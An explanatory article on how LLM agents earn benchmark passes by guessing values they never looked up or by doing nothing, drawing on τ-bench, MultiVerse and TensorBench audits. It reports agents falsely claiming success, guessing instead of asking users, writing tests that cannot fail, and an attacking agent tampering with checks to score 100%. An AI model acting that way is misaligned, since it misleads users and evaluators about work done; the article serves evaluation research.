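# How LLM agents pass evaluations by guessing or by doing nothing

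## What does it mean for an agent to pass a task, and what can a pass hide?

An LLM agent is a large language model that works on a task over several steps. At each step it can write a message or call a tool, which is a function that another program runs for it, such as a database search, a payment or a computer command. The model reads what the tool returns and uses it to choose the next step. Developers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks, and usually grade them with an automatic check. The check compares the database, answer or code that the agent leaves with an answer key, and returns pass or fail. The agent's score is the share of attempts that pass.

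An agent can produce the right result without having the skill that people take that score to measure, such as handling flight changes or repairing software. It gets full credit even if it correctly guesses a value that it should have looked up, or does nothing on a task where the right result happens to be no change.

### A flight change, from request to verdict

Much of the evidence about such passes comes from *τ-bench* (tau-bench), a benchmark from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. The benchmark (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) simulates two businesses, an online shop with 115 tasks and an airline with 50. The airline has a database of 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, which the agent can reach only through tools. Six of the thirteen tools write to the database, for example by booking or cancelling a flight. The others look things up, do calculations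 or hand the customer over to a human. The agent also gets a policy, a few pages of rules about changes, refunds and baggage.

The customer is a language model too. This simulated user improvises its side of the conversation from an instruction, hidden from the agent, that gives it a name, a request and some preferences. It can't see the agent's tool calls. It ends the conversation when the request is settled, and then the check runs. Simulated users also make mistakes. Yao and colleagues blamed them for 2 to 4% of the failed airline runs they read, and *Lost in Simulation* (2026) calls them unreliable proxies for human users.

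The following task is invented, but its parts come from τ-bench. Mia Li wants a later flight for her trip to Seattle. The agent asks for her customer ID and calls a tool that fetches customer profiles, using the ID as the call's argument, the value that specifies which record to fetch. The tool returns a profile with three reservation numbers, NO6JO3, AIXC49 and HKEG34, but the profile doesn't show which one is for Seattle. So the agent opens the reservations one by one and finds that AIXC49 is the Seattle trip, in economy class.

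Under the policy, customers may not change basic economy flights, but they may change others as long as the origin and destination stay the same. They have to name a card for the price difference, and the agent has to list the details and get an explicit yes before it makes any change. The agent searches for flights, gets the yes, and calls the tool for flight changes with the reservation number and the new flight. That tool does not enforce the rules on changes, so the change goes through even if the agent ignores the policy.

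The verdict is a product of two numbers, each of them 0 or 1:

reward = database match × text match

The database match is 1 if the final database is identical to the one in the answer key. The text match is 1 if the agent's messages contain the strings listed for the task, such as "54.04" and "41.64", two sums that a customer in one of the shop tasks wants to know. Some tasks, including Mia's, list no strings, so only the database match counts.

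This comparison is fair only if each task has exactly one correct final database. Annotators therefore drafted an instruction, ran an agent on it, and rewrote it until they saw no ambiguity. They ran more than 40 trials of every shop task. Princeton University's *Benchmark* page on the original airline tasks still lists known issues in 24 of the 50, including incorrect answer keys and policy contradictions, so scores on those tasks contain errors unrelated to guessing. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, a later version, corrects many of these issues, and success in its new banking tasks still depends on the updates to the database.

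### What a check reads and what it ignores

The database half of the τ-bench check is a final-state comparison, so a confident message from the agent doesn't affect the result. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives the example of an agent that ends by saying "Your flight has been booked". The test is whether the reservation exists in the database. But the comparison covers only the final state, not what the agent looked up, what it told the customer or whether the customer agreed. Yao and colleagues acknowledged at the outset that a pass may be "necessary but not sufficient" for a successful run, since an agent could return an order without the customer's confirmation.

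Text matching suits tasks that end in an answer, but it doesn't check where the answer came from. Requiring the whole string to match can also reject good answers. CORE-Bench asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers, and *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) describes one of its tasks in which the answer key gave the colour of a line as "blue" and "light blue" failed. If the reply only has to contain the right string, an agent can pass by listing every possible answer, as *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) points out.

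Unit tests run the agent's code on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected ones, so they miss errors that appear only on other inputs. Zhu and colleagues cite an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of software repairs, in which agents could pass with incorrect patches on 5.2% of the tasks. A pass can also hide poor work that led to a correct patch. *AgentLens* (2026) graded the process in 1,136 passing coding runs and classed 122 of them, or 10.7%, as "Lucky Passes", where a weak process happened to end in a correct patch.

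An LLM judge is a language model that reads an answer, or the whole run record (the log of messages, tool calls and tool outputs), and gives a verdict. Unlike the other checks, it can take the process into account, but it may give weight to the wrong parts of the record. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, tested five judge models on runs from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. In some runs the agent had succeeded, and in others it claimed a success that the database did not confirm. No set-up scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of real successes from false ones. The judges tended to take a confident closing message as evidence that the agent had finished the job.

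Anthropic advises developers to "grade what the agent produced, not the path it took", because agents regularly find valid routes that a test's designers did not foresee, and a check on the steps would fail those agents. Even grading the outcome can be too strict. Claude Opus 4.5 once failed a τ²-bench task because it found a loophole in the policy that got the customer a better deal. Anthropic's advice is reasonable, but a check on the outcome alone ignores the path, which is where the difference between a lookup and a guess shows up.

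### Two conditions for a sound result

Zhu and colleagues set out two conditions that a benchmark has to meet before its scores mean what people take them to mean. *Task validity* holds when a task is solvable if and only if the agent has the target capability. *Outcome validity* holds when the check passes if and only if the agent did the task. As a chain:

agent has the capability ⇔ agent does the task ⇔ check passes

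Inferring capability from a pass depends on both links in this chain. If either link fails, an agent without the skill may pass or an agent with it may fail. No benchmark could meet this standard exactly, because a skilled agent will sometimes make mistakes, but it is still a useful ideal. Popular benchmarks fall short of it by more than occasional mistakes would explain. Of the ten that Zhu and colleagues assessed, seven violated task validity and seven violated outcome validity.

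Suppose Mia's task comes in two versions. In one, she holds the economy ticket described above. In the other, she holds an old basic economy ticket, which the policy does not let her change, and she will accept no other arrangement. The answer key for the second version is the database exactly as it was at the start.

| Ticket | What the agent does | Final database | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Opens the reservations, finds the Seattle trip, gets a yes, changes the flight | AIXC49 on the later flight | Pass |
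| Economy | Picks AIXC49 off the profile without opening any reservation, changes the flight | AIXC49 on the later flight | Pass |
| Basic economy | Opens the reservations, finds the Seattle trip, applies the rule, explains the refusal | Unchanged | Pass |
| Basic economy | Sends an empty reply | Unchanged | Pass |

Guessing can work when something has already narrowed the options to a few. The guess in the second row had a one-in-three chance of being right. If the agent had picked NO6JO3, it would have altered a different trip of Mia's and failed. A made-up reservation number would have almost no chance, since six letters and digits allow about two billion codes.

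Repeated attempts expose some of this. Benchmarks often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts passes. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that all *k* attempts pass. An agent that picks one of Mia's three reservations at random on every attempt has a pass@4 of 1 − (2/3)⁴, about 80%, and a pass^4 of (1/3)⁴, about 1%. Pass^k therefore filters out most random guessing, but not an agent that makes the same lucky guess every time, or the empty reply, which passes on every attempt.

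An empty reply can fail a task even when the task includes a forbidden request. In Yao and colleagues' introductory example for τ-bench, a customer wants to change a basic economy ticket bought 21 hours earlier. The agent has to refuse the change, but the policy allows cancellation within 24 hours, and she asks for that instead. An agent that did nothing would leave the ticket in place and fail. Still, tasks where nothing should change are common enough that Zhu and colleagues' do-nothing agent passed 38% of the airline set.

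The guess is a failure of task validity. Mia has the flight she wanted, and the check correctly recorded that, but the agent never showed that it could find a booking. The empty reply is harder to classify. If the task was to leave the database alone, the agent did it without any skill, and task validity failed. If the task was to work out that the ticket can't be changed and to tell Mia so, the agent didn't do it, and outcome validity failed. Zhu and colleagues classify the case both ways, using it in their introduction as an example of broken task validity and tying it in their list of findings to two of their checks on outcomes. The label matters mainly for choosing the repair, which is either to change the task or to make the check cover more.

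### Guessed passes and no-action passes

A **guessed pass** is a pass that depends on a value the agent neither received, nor read, nor could derive from what it read. In the second row of the table, the agent had read the characters AIXC49 but nothing to show that AIXC49 was the Seattle trip, and the task depended on that link. An agent that adds up two fares it has looked up has derived the total, so it has not guessed. If an agent invents a value but later corrects it, the pass does not depend on the guess and is not a guessed pass. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator has to trace each argument to its source in the run record.

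Agents have passed real benchmarks by guessing. *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark that withholds some of the information a task needs, documents agents that passed without consulting the user, because a value they had generated matched the withheld answer. *EVIDENT* (2026), which tests agents that operate software through its graphical interface, labels a run "Hallucinated Success" when it succeeds although the agent never observed the supporting evidence.

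A **no-action pass** is a pass an agent gets without any action or investigation that the task called for. The definition includes investigation because refusing can be correct. The agent in the third row of the table wrote nothing to the database, but it earned its pass by opening the booking and applying the rule.

Both terms are narrower than others in the literature. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, use "corrupt success" for a τ-bench pass in which the agent broke a rule, misinformed the customer or disregarded the customer's wishes. They classify 27 to 78% of reported successes as corrupt. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found at least one procedural violation in 48 of 58 perfect-score runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet on τ²-bench. These figures are not rates of guessing. For example, a common violation across all of Claude's runs was writing to the customer and calling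 a tool in the same message, which the rules forbid but which need not affect the result.

Unlike guessing or doing nothing, deliberate tampering targets the check or its secrets, as when an agent overwrites the test files. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction. It reports a violation only where the run record shows a concrete mechanism, intent and a bearing on the grade, and it labels other passes achieved without the intended skill "unearned".

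A memorised answer comes from the model's training data, unlike a guess, but the two are hard to tell apart in practice. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) removed tools that a task required and found that agents sometimes produced the correct output anyway. The researchers read 100 such cases, and in 91 the agent had given its final answer without calling any required tool. They suggest memorisation as a possible explanation, but a lucky guess would leave the same record. Mohl and colleagues encountered the problem in a hacking task, where Claude Opus 4.6 used a program's secret key without taking any step to discover it. The key was public knowledge, and the model had apparently memorised it. The human grader was unsure whether this was a flaw in the benchmark or fair use of the model's knowledge.

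An agent may also falsely report success on a run that the check correctly marks as failed. Advani counted 616 such cases among 1,730 failed runs on τ²-bench. These false reports can mislead a customer or an LLM judge, but they don't raise a score based on the state of the database.

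## When does an agent that does nothing pass?

An agent that does nothing passes when the answer key describes the situation it started in. On τ-bench, the database half of the key comes from gold actions, the tool calls that an annotator recorded as the correct solution. The benchmark runs those calls on a fresh copy of the database and compares the agent's database with the result. If none of the gold actions writes anything, the copy doesn't change. A no-action agent, which is a script that calls no tools and sends an empty or fixed reply, leaves the same database behind. It passes a τ-bench task under this condition:

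database in the key = database at the start, and the key lists no required strings

This condition doesn't depend on how much work the task requires. A task can take a dozen lookups and still have an unchanged key.

### Where unchanged keys come from

Some tasks are deliberately infeasible, meaning that an agent cannot or must not carry them out. They are useful because without them, an agent that granted every request, allowed or not, could get a perfect score. Zhu and colleagues describe an infeasible task in which a customer asks for a cancellation and a refund. The agent should open the booking, check whether the ticket is refundable, and decline if it isn't. The answer key lists no required strings, so any run that leaves the database unchanged passes, even if the agent does nothing.

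Other tasks depend on a condition that turns out to be false. Suppose Mia Li, the invented customer with the Seattle trip, wants a later flight only if it costs at most $50 more, and the cheapest one costs $80 more. The policy allows the change. The agent has to find her trip, search for flights and calculate the price difference before it can know that she doesn't want the change. That is most of the work of changing a flight, but the correct final database is the same as the initial one.

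A task can also require writes that undo each other, as when a customer places an order and then cancels it. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), a study of how to check the lasting effects of agents' actions, used 206 tasks with writes from STATE-Bench, a set of shopping, travel and customer-support tasks. Nine of the 206 end with no net change. On those nine, comparing only final states can't distinguish a correct run from a run with no actions.

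Finally, a key that expects no change can be a mistake. If a gold action contains a value of the wrong type and the tool rejects the call, the replay writes nothing, even though the annotator meant to record a booking. If the customer asks for a flight on a date that has already passed, there may be nothing to book. If a request is ambiguous, the annotator may decide that nothing should change while a capable agent decides that something should. In these cases, an agent that stops early can pass while an agent that makes a sensible attempt fails.

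### What an empty reply scored

Zhu and colleagues' no-action agent passed 38% of the airline tasks (19 of 50) and 6% of the retail tasks (7 of 115). These are floor scores, the scores an agent with no skill gets on a benchmark. On the airline tasks, the no-action agent beat an agent built on an OpenAI model, which scored 35%. Zhu and colleagues attribute the 35% to GPT-4o, but Zhu attributes it to o3-mini-high in *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, a set of slides on the same work.

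The GPT-4o agent's score of 35% is 17 or 18 tasks out of 50. The script passed 19, so GPT-4o must have failed at least one of those 19. It probably failed several, because it surely passed some tasks that the script failed. So its lower score doesn't show that it was less useful than a blank reply. When a task has no required strings, the usual way to fail it is to change the database, so GPT-4o was probably making changes that the policy forbade or the customer didn't want. The infeasible tasks therefore measure whether an agent holds back when it should, but they can't measure whether it did so for a reason.

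GPT-4o scored about 61% on the retail tasks, so a floor of 6% matters much less there. The problem depends on the mix of tasks, so a single floor for all of τ-bench would be misleading.

An unskilled agent can sometimes pass a task that requires a string, even though the silent agent can't. Some tasks that leave the database unchanged require a string as short as "4", so Zhu and colleagues also tested an agent that outputs all the data it can reach. It passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks, one more airline task and four more retail tasks than the silent agent.

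WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on working copies of websites, can also pass an agent that does nothing. Some of its questions have no answer, and their key is "N/A". An LLM judge compares the agent's reply with the key, and Zhu and colleagues found that it accepts an empty reply as correct. An agent that never opens a page therefore gets the same credit as one that searches the site and reports that the information isn't there. Zhu and colleagues estimate that the unvalidated judge and WebArena's loose string matching together inflate scores by 1.4 to 5.2%.

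Some benchmarks don't have this problem. A no-action agent scores 0% on BIRD, which compares the results of the agent's database query with those of a reference query, so the agent has to submit a query that runs. Testing a benchmark for this problem takes only a trivial agent, not a capable model, but nine of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed had no published result for a trivial agent.

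### Better answer keys, same floor

Several groups have since repaired the airline tasks, mostly to fix errors that have little to do with silence. The curated set in Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, part of the university's leaderboard for agents, keeps 26 of the 50 tasks and drops the 24 with known issues. There are four kinds of reason for dropping a task:

- The key is wrong, for example because an expected value has the wrong type or the passenger details are incorrect.
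- The key contradicts the policy, for example by cancelling a flight that the policy protects or by issuing a compensation certificate to a customer who doesn't meet the preconditions.
- The description is ambiguous or leaves out something the agent needs.
- The task refers to dates in the past, which makes the requested action impossible.

Only some of these errors help an agent that does nothing. If the key includes a flight cancellation that the policy forbids, that agent fails, and so does one that reads the policy and correctly refuses to cancel.

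The scores suggest that the flawed tasks mostly lowered the scores of agents that tried to do them. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* gives results for 13 agents on all 50 tasks. Their scores range from 21.3 to 58.8% and average 44%, and four of the 13 are below the 38% score for empty replies. On the 26 clean tasks, scores range from 32.1 to 83.1% and average 62%. If both lists cover the same 13 agents, they passed only about a quarter of the tasks that Princeton dropped, so unearned passes must have been a small part of the problem with those tasks, at least for agents that usually act.

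Princeton's criteria for dropping a task don't include whether an agent can pass it by doing nothing. A well-specified refusal task stays in because its answer key is correct and its policy is clear. The clean subset gives a better estimate of what agents can do, but an agent that does nothing may still pass a substantial share of it.

Sierra has made similar repairs itself. For τ²-bench, it audited the simulated customers and patched faults such as conversations that ended too early and instructions with missing constraints. Many of its corrections for τ³-Bench (release 1.0.0, March 2026) came from outside audits, especially Amazon's τ²-Bench Verified, and several came from Anthropic.

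An agent that does nothing passes a database comparison when the reference solution also leaves the database unchanged. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) audited the official checks on 146 airline and banking tasks from the current code. For each task, they ran the reference solution, an empty run, harmless variants of the reference, and near misses with one step removed or one value slightly off. The reference solution writes nothing on 24 airline tasks and no banking tasks, so the empty run passes the database comparison on those 24. It gets full marks on 23 of them, because only one also requires the agent to include some information in its messages.

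That is a floor of 46% on the set's 50 airline tasks, higher than the 38% that Zhu and colleagues found on the original. Corrections to the keys may have contributed to the rise. If a key wrongly required cancelling a protected flight, the corrected key may require an unchanged database, so an agent that does nothing now passes a task it used to fail.

Retail scoring has changed more. *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026), a paper on long-horizon agents, sets out the scoring rules of the different releases. In 1.0.0, 112 of the 114 retail tasks are set to combine the database check with written assertions about the conversation, which an LLM judges, but only 40 tasks contain any assertions. On the other 74, the database check is the only test, and an empty reply would still pass any task whose answer key leaves the database unchanged. *When Should an Agent Refresh?* compares results only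 within one release, because both the tasks and the checks differ between releases. The shift in the airline floor is another reason to do so, since an agent could gain points between releases merely because more of the tasks now end in no change.

The new banking tasks are better protected. Zhang and colleagues' empty run failed every one of them.

### Empty patches and unread answers

Some tests require inaction by design. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether models call the right functions with the right values, has an irrelevance category. In this category, none of the available functions fits the request, and the correct response is to call none of them. The category is useful because models do call irrelevant functions. But a model that never calls a function gets every item in it right and fails only in the categories that require a call. A high irrelevance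 score is therefore weak evidence of ability unless it is reported with the scores from those other categories.

In coding benchmarks, the counterpart of an empty reply is an empty patch, a submission that changes no code. It normally fails because a repair task comes with tests that fail until someone fixes the bug. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this on 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, where the empty patch failed in every repeated run. Doing nothing also failed on each of 72 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0 and its science counterpart, where agents work through a command line.

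The protection disappears if the tests already pass before the agent starts. *TensorBench* (Yan and Kjolstad, 2026) asks agents to add features to Scorch, a framework for computing with large arrays of numbers. It has 199 tasks and no hidden tests for the new features. An agent passes a task if the existing test suite still passes, along with any tests the agent has added. If the existing suite passed at the outset, an agent that changed nothing and added no tests would pass all 199 tasks. The best real agent in the study, Claude Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's Claude Code, passed 64.8%.

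Yan and Kjolstad knew about this weakness and audited for it. They had two LLM judges read all 1,393 runs, which came from seven agents, and look for four patterns:

- added tests that never use the feature the task asked for
- existing tests that the agent had changed or weakened
- empty or cosmetic patches where the task needed new code
- added tests that pass whatever the code does

The judges only had to decide whether one of these patterns was present, not whether the code was correct. The overall rate was at most 1.5% for five of the seven agents, 5.4% for Gemini 3.1 and 17.0% for Qwen3. The last two rates were higher mainly because those agents added tests that could not fail. Yan and Kjolstad therefore treat the pass rates of these two agents, 31.7% and 22.1%, as looser upper bounds on what they really completed.

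Empty patches seem to have been a minor part of this, since the median passing patch changed between 324 and 808 lines, depending on the agent. That is evidence about how these agents behave when asked to write a feature, but it doesn't make the check any stronger. An agent trained to maximise the pass rate might behave differently.

TensorBench also accepts an unchanged repository, for a legitimate reason. Yan and Kjolstad argue that if a request turns out to be infeasible, the agent should leave the code alone rather than force in a change that breaks something. They inspected all 199 descriptions and judged that each describes a change a competent contributor could plausibly attempt. But as in the airline tasks, the rule passes both an agent that studied the code and concluded that the feature couldn't work and an agent that never opened a file.

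The crudest failure is a check that ignores the content of the answer. In April 2026 a team at the University of California, Berkeley published an audit of eight agent benchmarks. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the team's attacking agent scored 100% on six of them without solving a single task. Most of its methods were tampering, such as adding a short file that forces every test to pass. FieldWorkArena, a benchmark of field-work tasks, needed no tampering. A daily.dev summary of the team's post explains that the validator never checked the content of the answer, so an agent could score 100% by sending "{}", an empty data object. Any reply would have passed, so this result doesn't depend on infeasible tasks or unchanged keys.

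### Telling a refusal from silence

If an agent leaves the database alone because the request is impossible, it has responded correctly and the check is right to pass it. For agents that refuse for such a reason, the 38% isn't a flaw. Justified abstention, which means stopping, refusing or asking because a stated condition for acting isn't met, deserves full credit. In a company that handles refunds, it may be worth more than another successful booking.

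But the check also passes agents that withheld the refund without a reason. Zhu classes refusing after looking at the ticket as a true success and doing nothing as a false one. If the next customer has a refundable ticket, only the agent that looks at it will notice.

Current models nearly always write something, so a false success is more likely to come from an agent that refuses as soon as a request sounds risky, or hands every awkward customer to a human, than from one that sends a blank message. The handover tool in τ-bench doesn't write to the database, so an agent that used it immediately on all 19 unchanged tasks could pass them just as the script did.

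This matters more when developers use the check to improve an agent, not just score it. Zhang and colleagues point out that a self-improvement loop, in which an AI system repeatedly revises itself or its tools, uses a check to choose each new version. If the check has a flaw, the loop favours versions that exploit it. On the 23 airline tasks, an immediate refusal scores the same as a careful one and takes fewer steps, so the check does not reward care. Tasks that require a change would penalise immediate refusal, so the overall effect would depend on the mix of tasks.

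The most direct evidence that could separate the two agents is a lookup in the run record. If Mia holds a basic economy ticket, the record of a justified refusal contains a call that opened reservation AIXC49, followed by the refusal. An agent can falsely write that it checked the fare, but the environment logs only the calls it made. The current τ² code can already check for expected calls, but it doesn't count them on the tasks that most need this check, the 24 whose reference solution writes nothing.

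An evaluation should require a lookup before a refusal only when the rule behind the refusal depends on details the agent has to look up. If the rule depends on the fare, for example, the agent should have read the fare. In one of the airline tasks, a customer wants to remove a passenger from a reservation. The policy doesn't allow that, so an agent that knows the rule can refuse without looking anything up. To decide whether it may cancel the reservation instead, the agent does need the booking details.

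The agent's explanation is weaker evidence. Unlike silence, a message that says "basic economy tickets can't be changed" at least shows that the agent knows the rule and gives the customer useful information. But an agent could recite the rule without knowing which ticket the customer holds, and Advani found that LLM judges tend to believe confident messages. Veritas, Zhang and colleagues' system for writing checks automatically, takes this concern into account by using the conversation only for what the database can't show. In a refusal the database usually can't show anything, so the check has to rely on the record of the conversation and the tool calls.

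One way to prevent this is to require the agent to record part of its investigation in the database. In the banking tasks of τ², the agent logs a customer's identity check there. Zhang and colleagues took a successful banking run and deleted only the call that logged the check, along with its result. The customer still gave her date of birth in the conversation and the final card application was the same, but the official check failed the run. If a refusal task began with such a step, its key would differ from the starting database, so an agent that did nothing would fail. However, the record would show only that the agent made the identity check, not whether it went on to read the fare.

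Designers can also put a refusal and a required action in the same task. The customer who wants to remove a passenger also wants the cheapest direct round trip from New York to the West Coast. The correct run leaves the old reservation unchanged and books a new one, so an agent that does nothing fails. But an agent that overlooked the first request and handled only the second would produce the same database as one that considered the first request and refused it. A pass therefore shows that the agent can book a flight, but not whether it deliberately refused to remove the passenger.

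A matched pair of tasks gives better evidence, and nobody has to read the run record. The economy and basic economy versions of Mia's task form such a pair if her request is word for word the same and only the fare in the database differs. A silent agent fails the economy version, and an agent that always makes the change fails the basic economy version. An agent that consistently gets both right must be responding to the fare, which it can only learn by checking the database. An agent can still pass a single pair by luck, since one that tosses a coin between changing and refusing would get both right a quarter of the time.

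Zhu, Jin and colleagues, who wrote *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, recommend on their project site measuring the process as well as the outcome. Anthropic advises grading what an agent produces rather than the path it took, but that advice is hard to follow when the agent refuses. A refusal leaves nothing in the database to grade, so a designer who wants to know whether it was justified has to look at what the agent read before refusing.

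## How does an agent pass with a value it was never given?

Mia Li's agent can pass by picking AIXC49 off her profile without opening the reservation. An agent can get away with an unsupported value like this for several reasons:

- It can see a few candidates, and its habitual choice happens to be the one in the answer key.
- Something it read favours the right value without stating it.
- Its training gives it a good idea of what people usually mean.
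- The tool or the check ignores the argument, so any value would pass.

Some of these passes aren't guesses. An agent that draws a sound conclusion from what it read has derived the value. If nothing uses the argument, the pass doesn't depend on the value, although the agent still gets credit for a step it skipped or got wrong.

Researchers measure how often agents pass this way by giving them requests with a detail missing. Two benchmarks built this way produced very different results, mainly because their definitions of a correct answer differ.

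### Queries with a detail removed

*Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models* (Treviño, Contant and colleagues, 2025) introduces FAIL-TALMS, a benchmark built from 906 free online tools. GPT-4o wrote 575 complete queries for pairs of these tools, and human reviewers checked them. The researchers then manually deleted a detail that a tool needs as an argument, so "What is the weather in Pittsburgh?" became "What is the weather?" Some queries had more than one such detail, so this produced 599 underspecified queries.

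Each model first had to answer "yes", "no" or "IDK" (I don't know) when asked whether it had enough information or could find or infer it. A "no" skipped the query. An *unexpected success* is a "yes" followed by an answer that passes:

unexpected success rate = queries with both a "yes" and a pass ÷ all underspecified queries

GPT-4o's rate was 33% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 24%. The difference comes mostly from how often each model went ahead. GPT-4o answered "yes" to 82% of the queries, while Claude, which noticed the missing information more often, answered "yes" to 58%. Each model passed about 40% of the queries it said "yes" to. Both models date from 2024, so these figures don't describe current agents.

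One example is "How is the stock performance today?", which doesn't name a company. A model may take this to mean the S&P 500, the most widely followed index of US shares, and report on that. Treviño and colleagues describe this as a correct assumption. It leads to a sensible answer to the question as worded, but the model can't have recovered the missing detail, because the S&P 500 isn't a company.

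GPT-4o grades each answer five times, and the majority decides. The grading prompt contains the query, the answer and the tool outputs, and asks whether the answer completed the instruction. It has no field for the deleted detail, so GPT-4o can only judge whether the answer is plausible, and an agent can pass with a guessed value. GPT-4o agreed with human graders on 83.2% of 95 answers, but all 95 were answers to complete queries, so the comparison doesn't show how well it grades answers to queries with a missing detail.

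The tool descriptions may also have revealed some of the deleted details. The researchers gave GPT-4o a sample entry to imitate when writing queries. The sample query asks for artworks related to Monet, and the description of the museum's search tool lists "monet" as the default search term. An agent that saw a description like this could restore a deleted name by copying the default, without knowing what the user wanted.

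### A value that only the user knows

*MultiVerse* tests agents on simulated copies of services such as Gmail, Slack and Stripe. Each of its 100 multi-turn tasks leaves out something only the user knows, such as the new time for a family dinner. An annotator fixed the missing value in advance, and an attempt should pass only if the result matches it.

A language model plays the user, holds the hidden values, and deliberately reveals little. If the agent asks whom to send something to, the user gives a name but not the email address. The user declines questions about anything other than the hidden values, so the agent can't ask questions instead of searching the apps. The user may also correct an agent that states a specific wrong value before acting on it, for example "Booking it at 5pm for 30 mins" when the meeting should last an hour. Once the agent reports that it has finished, the user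 normally doesn't correct the mistake. Human reviewers found no violations of these rules in 97 of 100 conversations.

The agents were instructed to search the apps first and, if something wasn't there, to "ask the user for it instead of guessing". But no check in this setting enforces that. Code inspects the final state, one LLM judge compares the database changes with a reference solution, and on some tasks another judge compares the closing message with a reference reply. None of these checks uses the run record, so they can't detect whether the agent asked.

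The researchers ran twelve models in five harnesses, the programs that supply a model with tools and run its calls. With three runs of each task, that made 18,000 attempts. In 5,311 of them, or 29.5%, the agent finished without a reply from the simulated user. GPT 6 Astra got a reply in 96.2% of its attempts and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 47.7%. Agents usually got no reply because they hadn't asked the user for anything. In a review of 100 attempts without a reply, 99 contained no real request to the user, and the other contained only a question about optional edits.

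Not asking usually led to failure. Of the 5,311 attempts, 248 (4.7%) passed, compared with 50.5% of the attempts with a reply. One typical failure came from a bakery task in a related setting, which adds instructions about how to work. The user asked the agent to record a customer's extra bread rolls and croissants but didn't say how many. Gemini 3.1 Pro recorded one of each without asking. The user wanted 6 rolls and 24 croissants, so the attempt failed, although the agent had followed all five of the task's other instructions.

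The researchers reviewed all 248 passes to find out where the value came from:

| How the agent got the value | Passes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Default choice among candidates in the apps | 169 | 68% |
| Inference from evidence in the apps | 64 | 26% |
| Value generated without a list of candidates | 10 | 4% |
| None: the run broke a stated requirement that no check covered | 3 | 1% |
| Value recorded in an app after all | 2 | 1% |

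Most of the passes are therefore like picking AIXC49 from Mia's profile. The agent could see between two and fourteen candidates, but nothing in the apps recorded which one the user wanted. The choices weren't random. One task had ten playlists, and all 45 attempts that passed without asking chose the one whose name sounded like house music. The failed attempts that the reviewers compared with these all chose the same other playlist. Another task had two support tickets that were identical except that one had been updated more recently. All 21 passing attempts closed that one, and no attempt closed the other.

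The agents make the same choice on every run, so pass^k won't detect a shared tendency like this. If the annotator had chosen the other ticket, all 21 attempts would have failed.

Habits can also affect how models compare. In a third task, the agent had to pick one of three code branches, and the expected answer was the one named *clean*. Among attempts that didn't ask, Gemini 3.8 Flash tended to pick that branch and passed 10 of 14, while Claude Opus 4.6 tended not to and passed none of 8. This gap doesn't show which model is better at finding out what a user wants.

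The 64 inferences had better support. In one task, only one draft order was both large enough for personal delivery and dated the day of the relevant email, and the agents had read this before they acted. The ten generated values had the least support. They included a set of hashtags and a transit time that the model made up and that happened to match the hidden value.

The boundary between a default and an inference is uncertain. One LLM labelled all 248 attempts by comparing the hidden value with everything the agent had received before the decisive action. Without seeing those labels, a second LLM reviewed 90 of the attempts, including every one the first had marked as uncertain. They agreed on whether the agent had met the user's goal in 89 of the 90, but on where the value came from in only 68. They differed over whether choosing by a name or a genre counts as inference, and the second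 LLM would have moved 22 of the inferences to the default group. Another LLM review settled the disagreements using written definitions, and one of the human researchers reviewed all the results.

Of the 18,000 attempts, 6,659 passed, so the 248 are about 3.7% of all passes. Counting all 248 as failures would lower the overall success rate from 37.0% to 35.6%, but that is probably too harsh because some of them were sound inferences. Counting only the defaults and the generated values as failures would lower the rate to 36.0%.

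The effect is small on average but large on a few tasks. The 248 passes come from 21 of the 100 tasks, and three tasks account for 129 of them. Each task had 180 attempts, so agents passed about 24% of their attempts at those three tasks without asking.

The count also leaves out guesses in attempts where the user did reply. In one task, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro asked the user about the volume of some media and the details of a social post, but both had already logged a session time that they had inferred without asking.

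### Plausible answers and matching answers

The two older models passed about 40% of the time when they went ahead in FAIL-TALMS, while agents in *MultiVerse* passed 4.7% of the time when they finished without a reply. The rates differ mainly because of the grading. A grader that judges plausibility can accept any of the many plausible answers to "How is the stock performance today?", whereas the bakery order has only one correct pair of quantities.

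Other differences have the same effect. The MultiVerse tasks are long, so an agent can guess the hidden value and still fail on something else. Annotators also kept a task only if a reference model, chosen at random from three, failed it without help. This removes some tasks whose values are easy to guess, but only if the model that tried them passed by guessing. One of the three models was Opus 4.6, which never passed the branch task without asking, so such a filter can let that kind of task through.

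Neither figure is a general rate of guessing. Judging answers by plausibility overstates how often an agent recovers what the user meant, while checking them against a fixed value can understate how often the user would have been satisfied, since some people would be happy with either playlist.

The rate also depends on which details researchers remove. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, had an LLM pick out details in existing tasks and rate each for how much the task needs it (criticality) and how easily an agent could infer it (guessability). To find the details most worth removing, they ranked them by this score:

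priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

Besides using these ratings, the researchers ran agents on each shortened task and sorted the tasks by the results. Of 233 variants of tasks set in a simulated software company, 146 were "outcome-critical", meaning that every trial failed. Another 54 had mixed results, and 15 were "benign", meaning that agents reliably succeeded without the missing detail. The remaining 18 had turned into different but valid tasks. A benchmark could therefore make agents look very good or very bad at coping with missing information, depending on which of these groups it drew from.

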